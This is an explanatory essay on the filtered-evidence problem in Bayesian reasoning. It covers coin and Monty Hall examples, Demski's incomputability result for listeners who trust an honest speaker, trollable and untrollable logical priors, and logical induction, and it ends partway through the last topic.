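# The filtered evidence problem: reasoning about true statements chosen by a speaker

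## What is filtered evidence, and how is a Bayesian supposed to handle it?

Filtered evidence is true information that reached a listener because someone or something selected it. A defense lawyer filters evidence by calling only the helpful witnesses, and a car salesman does so by mentioning a car's new tires but not its gearbox. Neither has lied, but the listener can still end up with false beliefs because which truths they tell depends on things the listener cannot see.

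The standard answer in probability theory is that the listener should treat the fact that the speaker said something as the evidence, and ask what that fact indicates. This works very well for problems about coins and game shows. In March 2020, the researcher Abram Demski argued that no listener whose beliefs a computer can calculate can follow this rule in every case.

### The clever arguer

The usual illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI. In *The Bottom Line* he imagines two sealed boxes at an auction, one of which holds a diamond. Various signs help indicate which one, such as a blue stamp that appears more often on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. A "clever arguer" sells his services to the higher bidder, the owner of box B. He writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, and only then fills the space above with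 signs that favor B. The sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), adds that the law requires the arguer to say only true things, though he may omit some of what he knows, and that the listener cannot look at the boxes.

A Bayesian holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. To compare two hypotheses, the Bayesian multiplies the prior odds by the *likelihood ratio*, the likelihood under the first hypothesis divided by the likelihood under the second. If a stamp on box B is twice as likely when B holds the diamond as when it does not, seeing the stamp moves even odds to 2 to 1 in favor of B.

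Now suppose there are twelve independent signs, each twice as likely to point to the box with the diamond as to the empty one. Six point to A and six to B, so somebody who saw all twelve would stay at even odds. The arguer recites only the six that favor B. A listener who doubles the odds for each one arrives at 64 to 1 for B, a probability above 98 percent. This is *naive conditioning*: updating on X itself and ignoring how the listener came to hear X. It leaves out the listener's knowledge that the arguer picked these six signs. The mistake is tempting because the signs are real, and a Bayesian has to take account of everything known.

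### Three heads out of ten

Yudkowsky's simpler case is a coin, and Zack Davis works out the numbers in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. The coin lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, and both biases are equally likely at the start. The speaker flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. The probability that the coin favors heads, given this report, depends on the speaker's *protocol*, the rule for choosing what to say in each possible situation.

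Suppose the speaker chose flips 4, 6 and 9 in advance and would have reported them however they landed. Each head is twice as likely under the heads bias (2/3 against 1/3), so the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1 in favor of the heads bias, a probability of about 0.89. Naive conditioning is correct for this speaker because it gives the same odds.

Suppose instead that the speaker makes the same statement but is known to report every head and nothing else. Then the other seven flips must have been tails, and each tail halves the odds of a heads bias. The odds are now 8 × (1/2)⁷, or 1 to 16, and the probability of a heads bias drops to about 0.06.

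A speaker with a point to make might do something in between, and always name three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three to pick from. There are 120 ways to choose three flips out of ten, and by symmetry this speaker is as likely to name any one trio as any other. The probability of hearing "4, 6 and 9" is therefore 1/120 of the probability that the coin gave at least three heads, and the 120 cancels when one takes the ratio. What remains is a count of the cases with zero, one or two heads, in units of 1/3¹⁰ = 1/59,049:

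- Under the heads bias they come to 1 + 20 + 180 = 201, which leaves 58,848 for three heads or more.
- Under the tails bias they come to 1,024 + 5,120 + 11,520 = 17,664, which leaves 41,385.

The odds are 58,848 to 41,385, or about 1.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.59. The listener has learned from this speaker only that there were at least three heads, which was likely either way.

### One open door

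The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure. A car is behind one of three doors, each equally likely, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host opens door 3, shows a goat, and offers a swap to door 2. Naive conditioning on "the car is not behind door 3" gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each.

*Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (Rosenthal, 2008) solves the puzzle and its variants with one rule: if the alternatives start out equally likely, their new probabilities are proportional to how probable each one makes the observed evidence. Only the host's protocol changes from row to row.

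| Host's protocol | Likelihood if the car is behind door 1 | Behind door 2 | Behind door 3 | New probability of door 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips on a banana peel and falls against door 3, which happens to hide a goat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always reveals a goat behind an unpicked door, choosing at random if both hide goats | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Always reveals a goat behind an unpicked door, taking the lower-numbered one if both hide goats | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

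The last host is tired and opens the nearest door he can. If he crawls past door 2 to reach door 3, the car must be behind door 2. Rosenthal also gives the general case. If a host with a free choice opens door 3 with probability *p*, the likelihoods for a car behind doors 1, 2 and 3 are *p*, 1 and 0, and door 2 has probability 1/(1 + *p*), which ranges from 1/2 to 1. Yudkowsky adds a host who opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the winner, so switching always loses.

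People often defend the answer of 2/3 by saying that door 1 started with a probability of 1/3, and that the host couldn't have changed this because he was bound to show a goat somewhere. Rosenthal calls this solution "shaky" because it also gives 2/3 for the host who slipped, where the correct answer is 1/2. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Fallis and Lewis find such faulty shortcuts in many textbooks, articles and videos. They say these shortcuts violate what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the Principle of Total Evidence. The total evidence here is that this host opened this door and showed a goat, and it is safest to work out how likely all of that was under each hypothesis.

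### X, and "the speaker said X"

The general rule is to keep two propositions apart: X, and "the speaker said X". The listener observed the second, so the listener should update on the second. For every hypothesis H,

P(H | the speaker said X) is proportional to P(H) × P(the speaker said X | H).

The protocol affects the calculation through the last factor. Yudkowsky writes that "the spoken sentence is not the fact itself." If the speaker never lies, the listener loses no information by updating on "the speaker said X" instead of on X, because the former implies X and usually much more.

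Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, give an exact condition for when the shortcut is safe. They distinguish a "naive space", which contains only the ways the world might be, from a "sophisticated space", which also contains what the speaker would say in each. Conditioning on X in the naive space gives the right result if the speaker is equally likely to report X in every possible world where X is true. The speaker who fixed the three flips in advance meets this condition. The speaker who picks three heads at random violates it badly. If there were exactly three heads, he had to name those three, but if all ten flips were heads, he had only a 1 in 120 chance of naming them. His report therefore favors worlds with few heads, which is why the ratio is 1.4 to 1 instead of 8 to 1.

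Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition holds rather rarely. In Monty Hall, with a host who must reveal a goat behind an unpicked door, it cannot hold for both of the doors he might open. If the contestant picks door 1 and the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3. Naive conditioning is therefore right when he opens door 3 only if he also opens it every time the car is behind door 1. But then he opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so a contestant who sees door 2 open should be certain the car is behind door 3, while naive conditioning gives 1/2.

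The opposite mistake is to throw out whatever comes from a biased source. Yudkowsky warns against this in the same essay. The blue stamp on box B still counts as evidence. Somebody who already knows the best arguments on their own side cannot infer, from hearing the other side's, that more facts in their favor are still to come. Yudkowsky's advice to beware is for listeners who are new to a subject and hear only one side.

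All of this assumes the listener has roughly the right idea of the protocol. Davis points out that the selection never misleads a Bayesian who knows the protocol, but that one who thinks the speaker chose in advance which flips to report, when the speaker is actually reporting every head, will assign a probability of 0.89 instead of the correct 0.06. A listener who is unsure of the protocol can assign probabilities to several and average over them, though that gets difficult with a hostile speaker.

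Even when the protocol is known, the calculation can be very long. Grünwald and Halpern describe a computer that receives statements about which of 100 people have a disease, such as "at least 7 people have the disease". There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible worlds, far too many to list, and even checking that the statements are consistent may be hard. A program with enough time would still finish, but when the statements are about all the whole numbers, there are questions that no program can answer, however long it runs.

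### What a program cannot calculate

A function is *computable* if some program, given any input, halts with the right output. A set is computable if some program can decide in this way whether any given thing belongs to it. A reasoner has *computable beliefs* if some program can calculate the probability the reasoner assigns to any sentence, to any desired accuracy.

A set is *computably enumerable* if a program can list its members one by one, perhaps without ever finishing. The programs that eventually halt form such a set. We can list them by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and printing the name of each one when it halts. Every program that halts eventually appears on the list, but if a program hasn't appeared yet, waiting may never reveal whether it will.

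*Peano arithmetic*, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, with addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A computer can check proofs, so it can go through all strings of symbols in order of length and print the conclusion of each valid proof. PA's theorems are therefore computably enumerable. A sentence is *refutable* if its negation is a theorem, so a program can list the refutable sentences too. PA is consistent, meaning no sentence is on both lists, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem some sentences are on neither.

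No program can separate the two lists by halting on every sentence and answering yes to every theorem and no to every refutable sentence, even if it may give either answer to sentences on neither list. Logicians call the two sets *computably inseparable*. Imamura (2026) cites a 1958 paper by the logician Raymond Smullyan for this fact and notes, in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, that letting the program reply "I do not know" to the sentences on neither list does not help.

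In *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, Scott Aaronson poses the Consistent Guessing Problem. The input is a program that may print yes, print no or run forever. The task is to predict what it prints and always halt, with either guess allowed if the program runs forever. Suppose a program G could do this. Then one could write a program Q that takes the text of any program M, uses G to predict what M prints when given its own text, and prints the opposite. Q always halts because G does. Now give Q its own text. Since Q halts with a yes or no, G must predict its output correctly. But Q prints the opposite of G's prediction, so G cannot exist.

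A program that sorted theorems from refutable sentences would be such a guesser. If M prints yes, writing out its run step by step gives a PA proof of the sentence "M prints yes". If M prints no, the same kind of proof refutes that sentence. In both cases, the sorting program's verdict on the sentence would correctly predict what M prints.

This rules out a computable reasoner who is *logically omniscient*, meaning that it already believes everything that follows from what it accepts. A logically omniscient reasoner who accepts PA gives every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. If its beliefs were computable, a program could calculate any sentence's probability to within 1/4, then answer yes if the result is above 1/2 and no otherwise. The result would be at least 3/4 for a theorem and at most 1/4 for a refutable sentence. The program would therefore always halt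 and separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do. The same argument rules out a computable reasoner who only keeps every theorem above 2/3 and every refutable sentence below 1/3, since calculating to within 1/10 would tell them apart.

*Inductive Coherence* (2016) describes fully coherent probabilities as the final state of a reasoner that could think forever. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says a reasoner with less time has to choose between a probability distribution that no program can calculate and one that is inconsistent with the theory it is about. A reasoner with the second kind of distribution has *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from things it already accepts.

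The standard answer to filtered evidence relies on logical omniscience more than the examples suggest. The listener has to calculate P(the speaker said X | H). If the speaker's protocol is a program and X is a sentence of arithmetic, this can require knowing which sentences follow from which. The difficulty doesn't appear with ten coin flips because the listener can check all 1,024 outcomes.

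## Can a computable Bayesian listener always allow for the speaker's selection?

Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that a computable Bayesian listener cannot always allow for the speaker's selection. The listener in the argument hears an endless series of statements from one speaker and, as the standard answer requires, updates on the fact that the speaker made each one. Demski sets four conditions on this listener, none of which looks very demanding, and claims that no listener can meet all four. Demski labels the claim "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and supports it with a proof sketch.

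### The four conditions

- The listener has a *rich hypothesis space*: for any computably enumerable set of statements, the listener gives some probability to the speaker listing that set.
- The listener believes in the speaker's *honesty*: P(X | the speaker claims X at time *t*) = 1, whenever the claim has a positive probability.
- The listener is *minimally consistent*: the probabilities of X and of its negation add up to at most 1.
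- The listener has *computable beliefs*, in the sense defined earlier.

A computable listener can have a rich hypothesis space if it considers only speakers it can keep up with, who do a small fixed amount of computing before each statement. When such a speaker has nothing new to say, it stays quiet or says "1 = 1" and keeps working. Any program that lists a set can be slowed down in this way and still list the same set, apart from the filler. Demski intends to exclude speakers who read out the answers to the halting problem, or who have slightly more computing power than the listener.

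We can easily build a computable prior over these slow speakers by numbering the programs and giving them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. To find the probability of a given run of statements to within 1/1,000, we run the first ten programs and add up the weights of those whose output matches. The remaining programs have a total weight of less than 1/1,000.

The usual assumption about filtered evidence is that the speaker is honest, meaning they can choose which true statements to share but can't make up false ones. Minimal consistency is a very weak requirement, since even a listener who gives every sentence a probability of 1/2 meets it.

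The demand has to be weak, because a logically omniscient listener with computable beliefs is impossible even without a speaker. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) give a proof of this in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* and end by asking for a "middle ground" between such a listener and one who ignores logic. Demski's listener falls within that middle ground but close to the listener who ignores logic, since it needn't even know that "A and B" implies A.

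Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) argue in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* that computable probability theory is a fitting way to model realistic Bayesians. Any listener that runs on a computer seems to need computable beliefs of some kind.

The first condition should be limited to speakers who never contradict themselves. As worded, it also covers a speaker who asserts both X and its negation, because the set containing just those two sentences is computably enumerable. A listener who had heard both would have to be certain of both, and the two probabilities would add up to 2. The conditions would then contradict each other even if the listener did not have to be computable. The proof still works with this limit, because the only speaker it uses is one who lists the theorems of PA.

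### The proof

Let H be the hypothesis that the speaker is running one particular program, which goes through all PA proofs in order and states each conclusion. Suppose the listener gives H some positive probability, however small, and the speaker's statements match H so far. H predicted each of them with certainty, so by Bayes' rule

P(H | the first *n* statements) = P(H) / P(the first *n* statements).

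The numerator, P(H), never changes. The denominator shrinks as rival hypotheses make wrong predictions and drop out. The only rivals that never drop out list the same theorems as H in the same order forever, so we can count them as part of H. The denominator therefore falls toward P(H), and the fraction rises toward 1. If H starts with probability 0.001, it passes 0.6 once the prior probabilities of the surviving rivals add up to less than about 0.00067.

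The same thing happens with black ravens, an example that *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) works out. If half the prior is on "all ravens are black" and the other half is spread evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens, the probability of seeing *n* black ravens in a row is 1/2 × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 1). Dividing 1/2 by this gives the new probability that all ravens are black, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 0.9 after eight ravens. With a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.5, it takes 99 ravens for this probability to pass one half.

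The proof works with any positive weight, so it does not rely on giving simpler hypotheses more weight, as Bayesian theories of induction often do. A smaller weight only means a longer wait. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* contains a theorem that makes a similar point about prediction. If the true hypothesis has prior weight *w*, the total expected error of a Bayesian's predictions, measured in a certain way, is at most ln(1/*w*), so simplicity matters only if it affects *w*. The bound is about 7 for a weight of one in a thousand and about 14 for one in a million.

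Suppose the listener has heard enough for P(H) to reach 0.6. If H is true, the speaker will eventually state any given theorem T, so the probability that the speaker claims T is at least 0.6. By honesty, the probability of T itself is also at least 0.6. The negation of a refutable sentence R is a theorem, so it has probability at least 0.6, and by minimal consistency, R has probability at most 0.4.

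If the listener's beliefs were computable, a program could calculate each one to within 0.05 and answer yes whenever the result was above 0.5.

| Sentence | Listener's probability | Calculated to within 0.05 | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem of PA | At least 0.6 | At least 0.55 | Yes |
| Refutable sentence | At most 0.4 | At most 0.45 | No |
| Neither | Anything | Anything | Either |

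This program would halt on every sentence and separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. No program can do this, so the listener's beliefs are not computable. *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics* (2022) gives a stronger result, that the two sets are "effectively inseparable". Roughly, from the text of any program that answers correctly on both sets, one can construct a specific sentence on which the program never answers.

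The trouble is already present in the prior, before P(H) reaches 0.6. Each updated probability is one prior probability divided by another, and as Mercier and colleagues note, dividing one computable quantity by another gives a computable result as long as the second isn't zero. So if the updated beliefs are not computable, the prior wasn't either. The problem therefore arises even if nobody recites the theorems of PA to the listener, as long as the listener thinks somebody might.

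### Why this is surprising

Demski stresses that the difficulty remains even when the speaker's algorithm is "so simple that you can predict what it will say next." The argument does not require a speaker who is hard to model, such as a lawyer whose reasons for calling one witness and not another may be obscure.

A listener who is confident of H can predict the next statement by running the same program one step ahead. But the probability of X depends on whether the speaker will *ever* say X. If the speaker hasn't said X yet, running the program for longer may never settle that.

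Weaker sets of conditions don't cause this problem. Suppose a listener predicts the speaker's next statement perfectly but assigns probability 1/2 to every sentence of arithmetic, whatever anyone says. It has a rich hypothesis space and computable, minimally consistent beliefs, but it doesn't believe what it hears. A listener who is sure that the speaker will stop after a hundred statements lacks a rich hypothesis space, but it can believe every statement and still have computable beliefs, because it can run each hypothesis to the end of the speech.

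### The formal set-up and its gap

In textbook probability theory, an event is a set of possible worlds, and "not X" is the set of worlds where X fails. Putting arithmetic into that framework in the obvious way would reintroduce logical omniscience, since a theorem holds in every world and so gets probability 1. Demski instead embeds the sentences of arithmetic in a space of events without requiring the events to copy the sentences' logical structure. The events for X and "not X" needn't together cover all the possibilities, and the event for "A and B" needn't be the overlap of the events for A and B. The events themselves still obey the laws of probability, which the proof uses to get from P(H) to the probability that the speaker claims T.

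Letting the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to less than 1 affects which beliefs a program can approximate. Consider a listener who gives 1 to every theorem of PA and 0 to every other sentence. This is minimally consistent. No program can calculate these beliefs to a known accuracy, but one can approach them from below by starting each sentence at 0 and moving it to 1 if it finds a proof. Mercier and colleagues rule out even this for their listener, who has to divide a probability of 1 between X and its negation. Demski's theorem is narrower and applies only to beliefs that a program can calculate to a known accuracy.

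Demski admits a gap in the sketch. The rich hypothesis space condition requires the listener to give some probability to the speaker listing the set of theorems of PA, but it doesn't specify an order. The proof follows one program that lists them in one order. A listener could spread its probability over the infinitely many possible orders so that no single order gets any. Then P(H) is zero for every H, and no amount of matching statements will raise it.

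A standard result, which *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024) calls a cornerstone of Bayesian epistemology, seems to close this gap. By Lévy's upward theorem, a Bayesian's estimate of a quantity converges to the true value with probability one as the relevant observations come in. Let the quantity be 1 if the speaker lists all the theorems of PA and nothing else, in any order, and 0 otherwise. The listener gives positive probability to the value 1. So in some speeches where the value is 1, the listener's probability that it is 1 must approach 1, and some finite run of statements must take that probability past 0.6. From there the proof works as before, with "lists the theorems in some order" in place of H. This argument assumes that the laws of probability extend to infinite sums, as they do in the usual axioms.

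### Could the listener be mistaken, or less trusting?

In the comments under *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, one reader asks why the listener couldn't be wrong about what the theorems are. Let T be a theorem that the speaker hasn't reached yet. The listener might give probability 0.01 to the speaker claiming T and 0.99 to the speaker claiming its negation.

Demski replies that these numbers are incompatible with a probability above one half for H. H implies that the speaker will eventually state T, possibly at a very distant step, and a consequence of H cannot be less probable than H. The commenter suspects that the listener may not have worked out yet what H implies. Demski answers that Bayesian belief doesn't allow for such a delay, because if a hypothesis implies something, it does so now. This is correct, but it is also what's odd about Bayesian probability, since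 people often accept axioms without having any opinion on most of the theorems.

Another worry is that Löb's theorem might make trusting PA contradictory in itself. By this theorem, if PA proves "if X has a PA proof, then X", then PA proves X. For example, if PA proved "if 0 = 1 has a PA proof, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. Since PA is consistent, it cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

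But the listener is not PA. Adding to PA the assumption that PA's theorems are true gives a stronger theory that is still sound. Problems arise when the assumption also covers the new theory's own theorems. Demski's listener makes no such assumption and doesn't have to derive anything.

An example also shows that the rich hypothesis space, honesty and minimal consistency can hold together. Suppose a listener counts X as true exactly when the speaker will say X at some point. Hearing X then makes the listener certain of X. The speakers under consideration never contradict themselves, so the listener's probabilities for X and its negation add up to at most 1. The only problem is that no program can calculate this listener's beliefs.

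A more practical objection is that nobody is perfectly honest. Demski replies that the listener only has to give perfect honesty a nonzero probability. One can then ask for the probability of X given that the speaker is honest, and failing to compute these conditional beliefs seems about as bad as failing to compute unconditional ones.

The proof also works when the listener doesn't fully trust the speaker. Suppose the listener always thinks that anything the speaker says has at least a 90 percent chance of being true. With P(H) at 0.6, every theorem has a probability of at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and every refutable sentence at most 0.46, which still separates them. Since P(H) can get arbitrarily close to 1, the proof works for any fixed level of trust above one half.

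Trust that depends on the statement would block the proof. A listener might believe the speaker about short sums but increasingly doubt longer and stranger claims, until it gave some theorems a probability below one half. A sensible person treats a stranger who recites mathematics this way. But this listener has to give up the usual assumption about filtered evidence, that whatever the speaker says is true.

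### Is the problem really about filtering?

The longest exchange in the thread is about whether the theorem has anything to do with filtered evidence. The objector uses another participant's version of the problem, in which Alice listens to Carol, and says the result needs two conditions. Alice must believe that Carol is always honest, and for every statement Carol will ever make, Alice must already think it more likely than not that Carol will make it. The objector says the difficulty comes entirely from the second condition, because Alice can't have a perfect model of Carol, whether Carol is honest or a liar.

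The participant who had restated the problem replied that Alice can believe either condition, but not both at once, if "believing" something means behaving in the best way given that it is true. Demski added that each of the theorem's assumptions, taken alone, is compatible with having a perfect model of Carol among the hypotheses.

A sharper version of the objection does not rely on honesty or minimal consistency. Suppose that P(H) is 0.6 and that the listener can compute, for any sentence X, the probability that the speaker will eventually say X. Under H, the speaker eventually says every theorem of PA and nothing else, so this probability is at least 0.6 if X is a theorem and at most 0.4 if it is not. A program that calculated the probability to within 0.05 could therefore decide which sentences are theorems of PA, and no program can do that.

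Demski's listener could avoid this argument by having no computable probability that the speaker eventually says X. It would still assign probabilities to X and to what the speaker says at each particular time. But honesty rules out this escape, because it makes P(X) at least as high as the probability that the speaker ever says X.

So the objector is right about where the incomputability comes from, and Demski is right that honesty extends it from predictions about a speaker to beliefs about the world. Selection in the everyday sense plays little part, since the speaker in the proof doesn't hold back any theorems. The connection with filtered evidence is that the remedy ignores the speaker's selection. A naive listener, who updates on X alone, needs no hypotheses about the speaker and never has to consider H, but is open to *trolling*, in which a speaker drives its beliefs up and down at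 will by choosing which true statements to prove.

Demski grants much of this in the thread, and explains that the post is framed around filtered evidence because the idea came from a confusion about it. In that form, the argument is mainly a challenge to orthodox Bayesians. Demski concedes that, for research purposes, it would be better framed as a negative result about priors over logic. Sam Eisenstat, whom Demski credits for conversations behind the post, had devised a prior that resists trolling, and the open question was whether anyone could modify it to learn richer patterns.

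## What can a limited reasoner give up to escape the result?

A reasoner that runs on a computer cannot give up computable beliefs, and minimal consistency is such a weak requirement that few people would want to drop it. The reasoner could instead give up the rich hypothesis space, the belief that the speaker is honest, or the proof's background assumption that the listener revises its beliefs only by Bayes' rule. Researchers have tried dropping each of these.

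### Having no theory of the speaker

The simplest way to do without a rich hypothesis space is to have no hypotheses about the speaker and update on X alone. When the statements are about mathematics, this leaves the listener open to trolling. Demski described the problem in 2016 in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* and credits its simplest version mainly to the researcher Scott Garrabrant.

In this version the listener has computable beliefs, understands the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and gives no theorem a probability of zero. Take any sentence A that the listener is unsure about. There must be a theorem B such that P(B | A) is at most 1/2. If there were no such theorem, then given A, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2. A program could then separate the two by calculating these probabilities, which is impossible.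 (If the program can only approximate the probabilities, the bound is very slightly above 1/2, which makes no practical difference.)

The speaker now proves "A implies B", which is true because B is a theorem and every statement implies a theorem. This rules out none of the cases where A is false, since "A implies B" holds automatically in them. Among the cases where A is true, only those where B is also true survive. The proof therefore multiplies the odds of A by P(B | A), which is at most 1/2. The speaker can repeat this with a new B each time, and five such proofs take even odds to 1 to 32 or lower, a probability of at most 1 in 33. To push the belief back up, the speaker does the same with "not A". This can go on for as long as nobody proves or refutes A, and the speaker never says anything false.

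People sometimes react to proofs in this way. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, which uses the axiom of choice to prove that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Someone who hears about it may start to doubt the axiom because it implies something they thought very unlikely.

Demski worried less about hostile speakers than about reasoners that troll themselves. A reasoner that searches for its own proofs has to search in some order, and a bad order could have the same effect as a troll.

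During a discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, someone suggested that the problem came from ignoring the source of the information. This is the standard answer to filtered evidence, applied to proofs. If a person shows you balls from a ball pit, what you conclude about the colors in the pit should depend on how they pick the balls. Likewise, a listener who expects a troll to present evidence against A could discount that evidence.

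Demski soon argued that predicting the troll doesn't help. Let A be a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, and let the troll go through all the theorems of PA in some simple order, B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, proving "A implies B₁", then "A implies B₂". Each proof multiplies the listener's odds of A by the probability of the next theorem, given A and the theorems so far. If the listener is good at predicting sequences, they should expect each theorem, so each proof should have little effect, but together the factors multiply to the probability that all the theorems are true, given A.

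If this product stayed above zero, then after enough proofs the factors still to come would multiply to more than 0.9. Given A and the theorems so far, the listener would have to give every remaining theorem a probability of at least 0.9, and every refutable sentence at most 0.1. A program could again separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible. So the product must shrink to zero, and the odds of A shrink with it. This troll needs no skill and works even on listeners with far more computing power than it has.

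### A speaker who draws at random

In 2018, Sam Eisenstat found a prior that trolls cannot manipulate in this way, which Demski explains in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The method builds an endless list by drawing sentences at random, where each sentence has a fixed, nonzero chance of being drawn. It discards any sentence that contradicts those already on the list by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone. The prior probability of A is the chance that A appears anywhere on the list.

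Demski had already used lists like this. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the list as the order in which the listener hears the sentences. If A is the fifth sentence someone proves to the listener, the listener updates on "A is fifth on the list", which is more specific than "A is true". The listener therefore follows the standard answer by updating on the fact that it heard A at that point. Its theory of the speaker is that the speaker is honest and picks statements at random. The listener meets Demski's conditions of honesty, minimal consistency and computable beliefs, and gives up only the rich hypothesis space.

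Trolling fails because the next sentence could always be A itself. Suppose A and "not A" each have a 0.01 chance of being drawn. As long as A is undecided, each has at least that chance of coming next, however many implications the troll has proved. The listener's probability for A therefore stays between 0.01 and 0.99.

The same fact makes the beliefs computable. Each draw has at least a 1 percent chance of settling A, so after 1,000 draws the chance that A is still unsettled is less than 1 in 20,000. A program can calculate the probability of A to that accuracy without looking further down the list.

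Under Eisenstat's prior, the listener's probability for each sentence also converges as it hears more theorems, even if nobody ever proves or refutes the sentence. The final value depends only on which sentences the listener eventually hears, not on their order. If those sentences include every theorem of PA, the final probabilities are fully coherent.

A listener that treats each sentence as a random draw cannot learn how the speaker chooses. If somebody recites the theorems of PA in alphabetical order for a year, this listener still expects the next one to be a random draw. In the ball pit, it could see a thousand blue balls in a row and would not conclude that the person prefers to show blue ones. The bounds on its beliefs are also loose for most sentences. The chances of drawing each sentence add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 0.01 or more. For nearly all the others,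 a belief can still move across almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

Nine days after Demski's post, Alex Appel's *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* tried to fix the first problem. Appel adds a pool of small programs, each of which reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit. A program is removed from the pool if it runs too slowly, rejects the sentences the listener has heard, or rejects both A and "not A" as the next sentence. When the remaining programs disagree about what comes next, a weighted draw settles it, and the losing programs are removed. Appel expects that as real theorems come in, the programs that match reality will come to dominate.

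Appel's listener can learn to trust a program that prints true sentences by using a rule that rejects any list containing both "the program printed A" and "not A". But the listener still gives no positive probability to the program's whole infinite output being true. Appel thinks any prior of this kind has this limitation, because nobody can say in advance whether the program will ever print a given sentence. Demski's later proof involves the same obstacle. Appel suggests that trusting the program case by case is nearly as good.

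Appel left two problems open. A rule can work for a long time and then reject both A and "not A", so the listener expects some correct rules to stop applying one day. The prior is also poorly suited to predicting what the speaker will say. The listener's beliefs stay computable only if the prior includes the assumption that A or "not A" will come up fairly soon, but a listener who knows the speaker well may be sure that neither will come up for a very long time.

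### Believing the speaker only so far

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning, proposed a different way out in the comments under Demski's 2020 post. Kosoy restated the problem in terms of Alice and Carol, an adviser who answers questions. The two things Alice might learn about Carol are that her answers are right and that they come from a certain program, which Alice can simulate.

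Kosoy treats each of these as an *incomplete hypothesis*, one that predicts some features of the world and leaves the rest open. "Carol's answers are right" connects what Carol says with the facts, but doesn't predict what she will say. The simulation predicts what she will say, but not whether it is true. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything, so a Bayesian who accepts both must also accept their joint implication that every answer the program will ever give is right. This step makes the beliefs uncomputable. Alice can learn to rely on Carol's answers when she hears them and to predict Carol's next answer, without being able to learn the full conjunction.

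Alice can learn a limited version of the claim that whatever Carol's program says is right. Suppose she believes this only for what the program says within 1,000 steps. She can then simulate the program for 1,000 steps and believe the results before Carol has said anything. If the program reaches a theorem at step 1,001, Alice may have no particular opinion about that theorem yet. She can set the limit higher than 1,000, but she needs some limit.

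Alice gives up very little of Demski's honesty condition, since she still believes everything Carol actually tells her. But Demski worried about what this would mean for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. An AI system might trust its adviser and model her accurately, and still not take account of what she would say after thinking for longer than the limit allows.

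Kosoy and Appel have since developed incomplete hypotheses into a theory called infra-Bayesianism. In this theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and an agent chooses the action with the best worst-case result across the set. Such an agent may no longer have a single probability for X.

Another option is to add a little noise to the listener's evidence, which works for a related problem. In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) constructed two random numbers between 0 and 1 whose joint distribution a program can calculate, but where the distribution of one number given the exact value of the other encodes the halting problem. So no general method, however slow, can calculate conditional probabilities. They also proved that the difficulty goes away if the measurement contains random error that is independent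 of everything else and has a smooth, bounded and computable distribution, such as a bell curve.

The usual formula for conditional probability fails for an exact measurement of a continuous quantity, because the measurement has probability zero and the formula divides zero by zero. If the measurement has noise with a known distribution, a program can instead calculate how well each possible true value fits the reading and take a weighted average. But the program still can't calculate how small the noise must be for its answer to come within a given distance of the noise-free answer.

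The listener hears one sentence from a list, rather than a measurement on a continuous scale, and each sentence it might hear has positive probability. Ackerman and colleagues show that conditioning on discrete observations like this is already computable if the joint distribution is. The problem for Demski's listener is in the prior, and making the evidence less precise doesn't change the prior. Supposing that the speaker makes random mistakes doesn't help either, since the proof doesn't require the listener to trust the speaker completely.

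### Changing beliefs without Bayes' rule

Demski prefers to give up strict Bayesian updating. The main example is logical induction, which *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes as a stock market. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. Traders buy and sell while a slow process proves theorems one by one. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

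For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader can buy one share a day. Once the sentence has been proved, each share pays out a dollar, so the trader makes 50 cents a day from then on. A logical inductor's prices cannot let a trader profit like this indefinitely, so the price has to rise.

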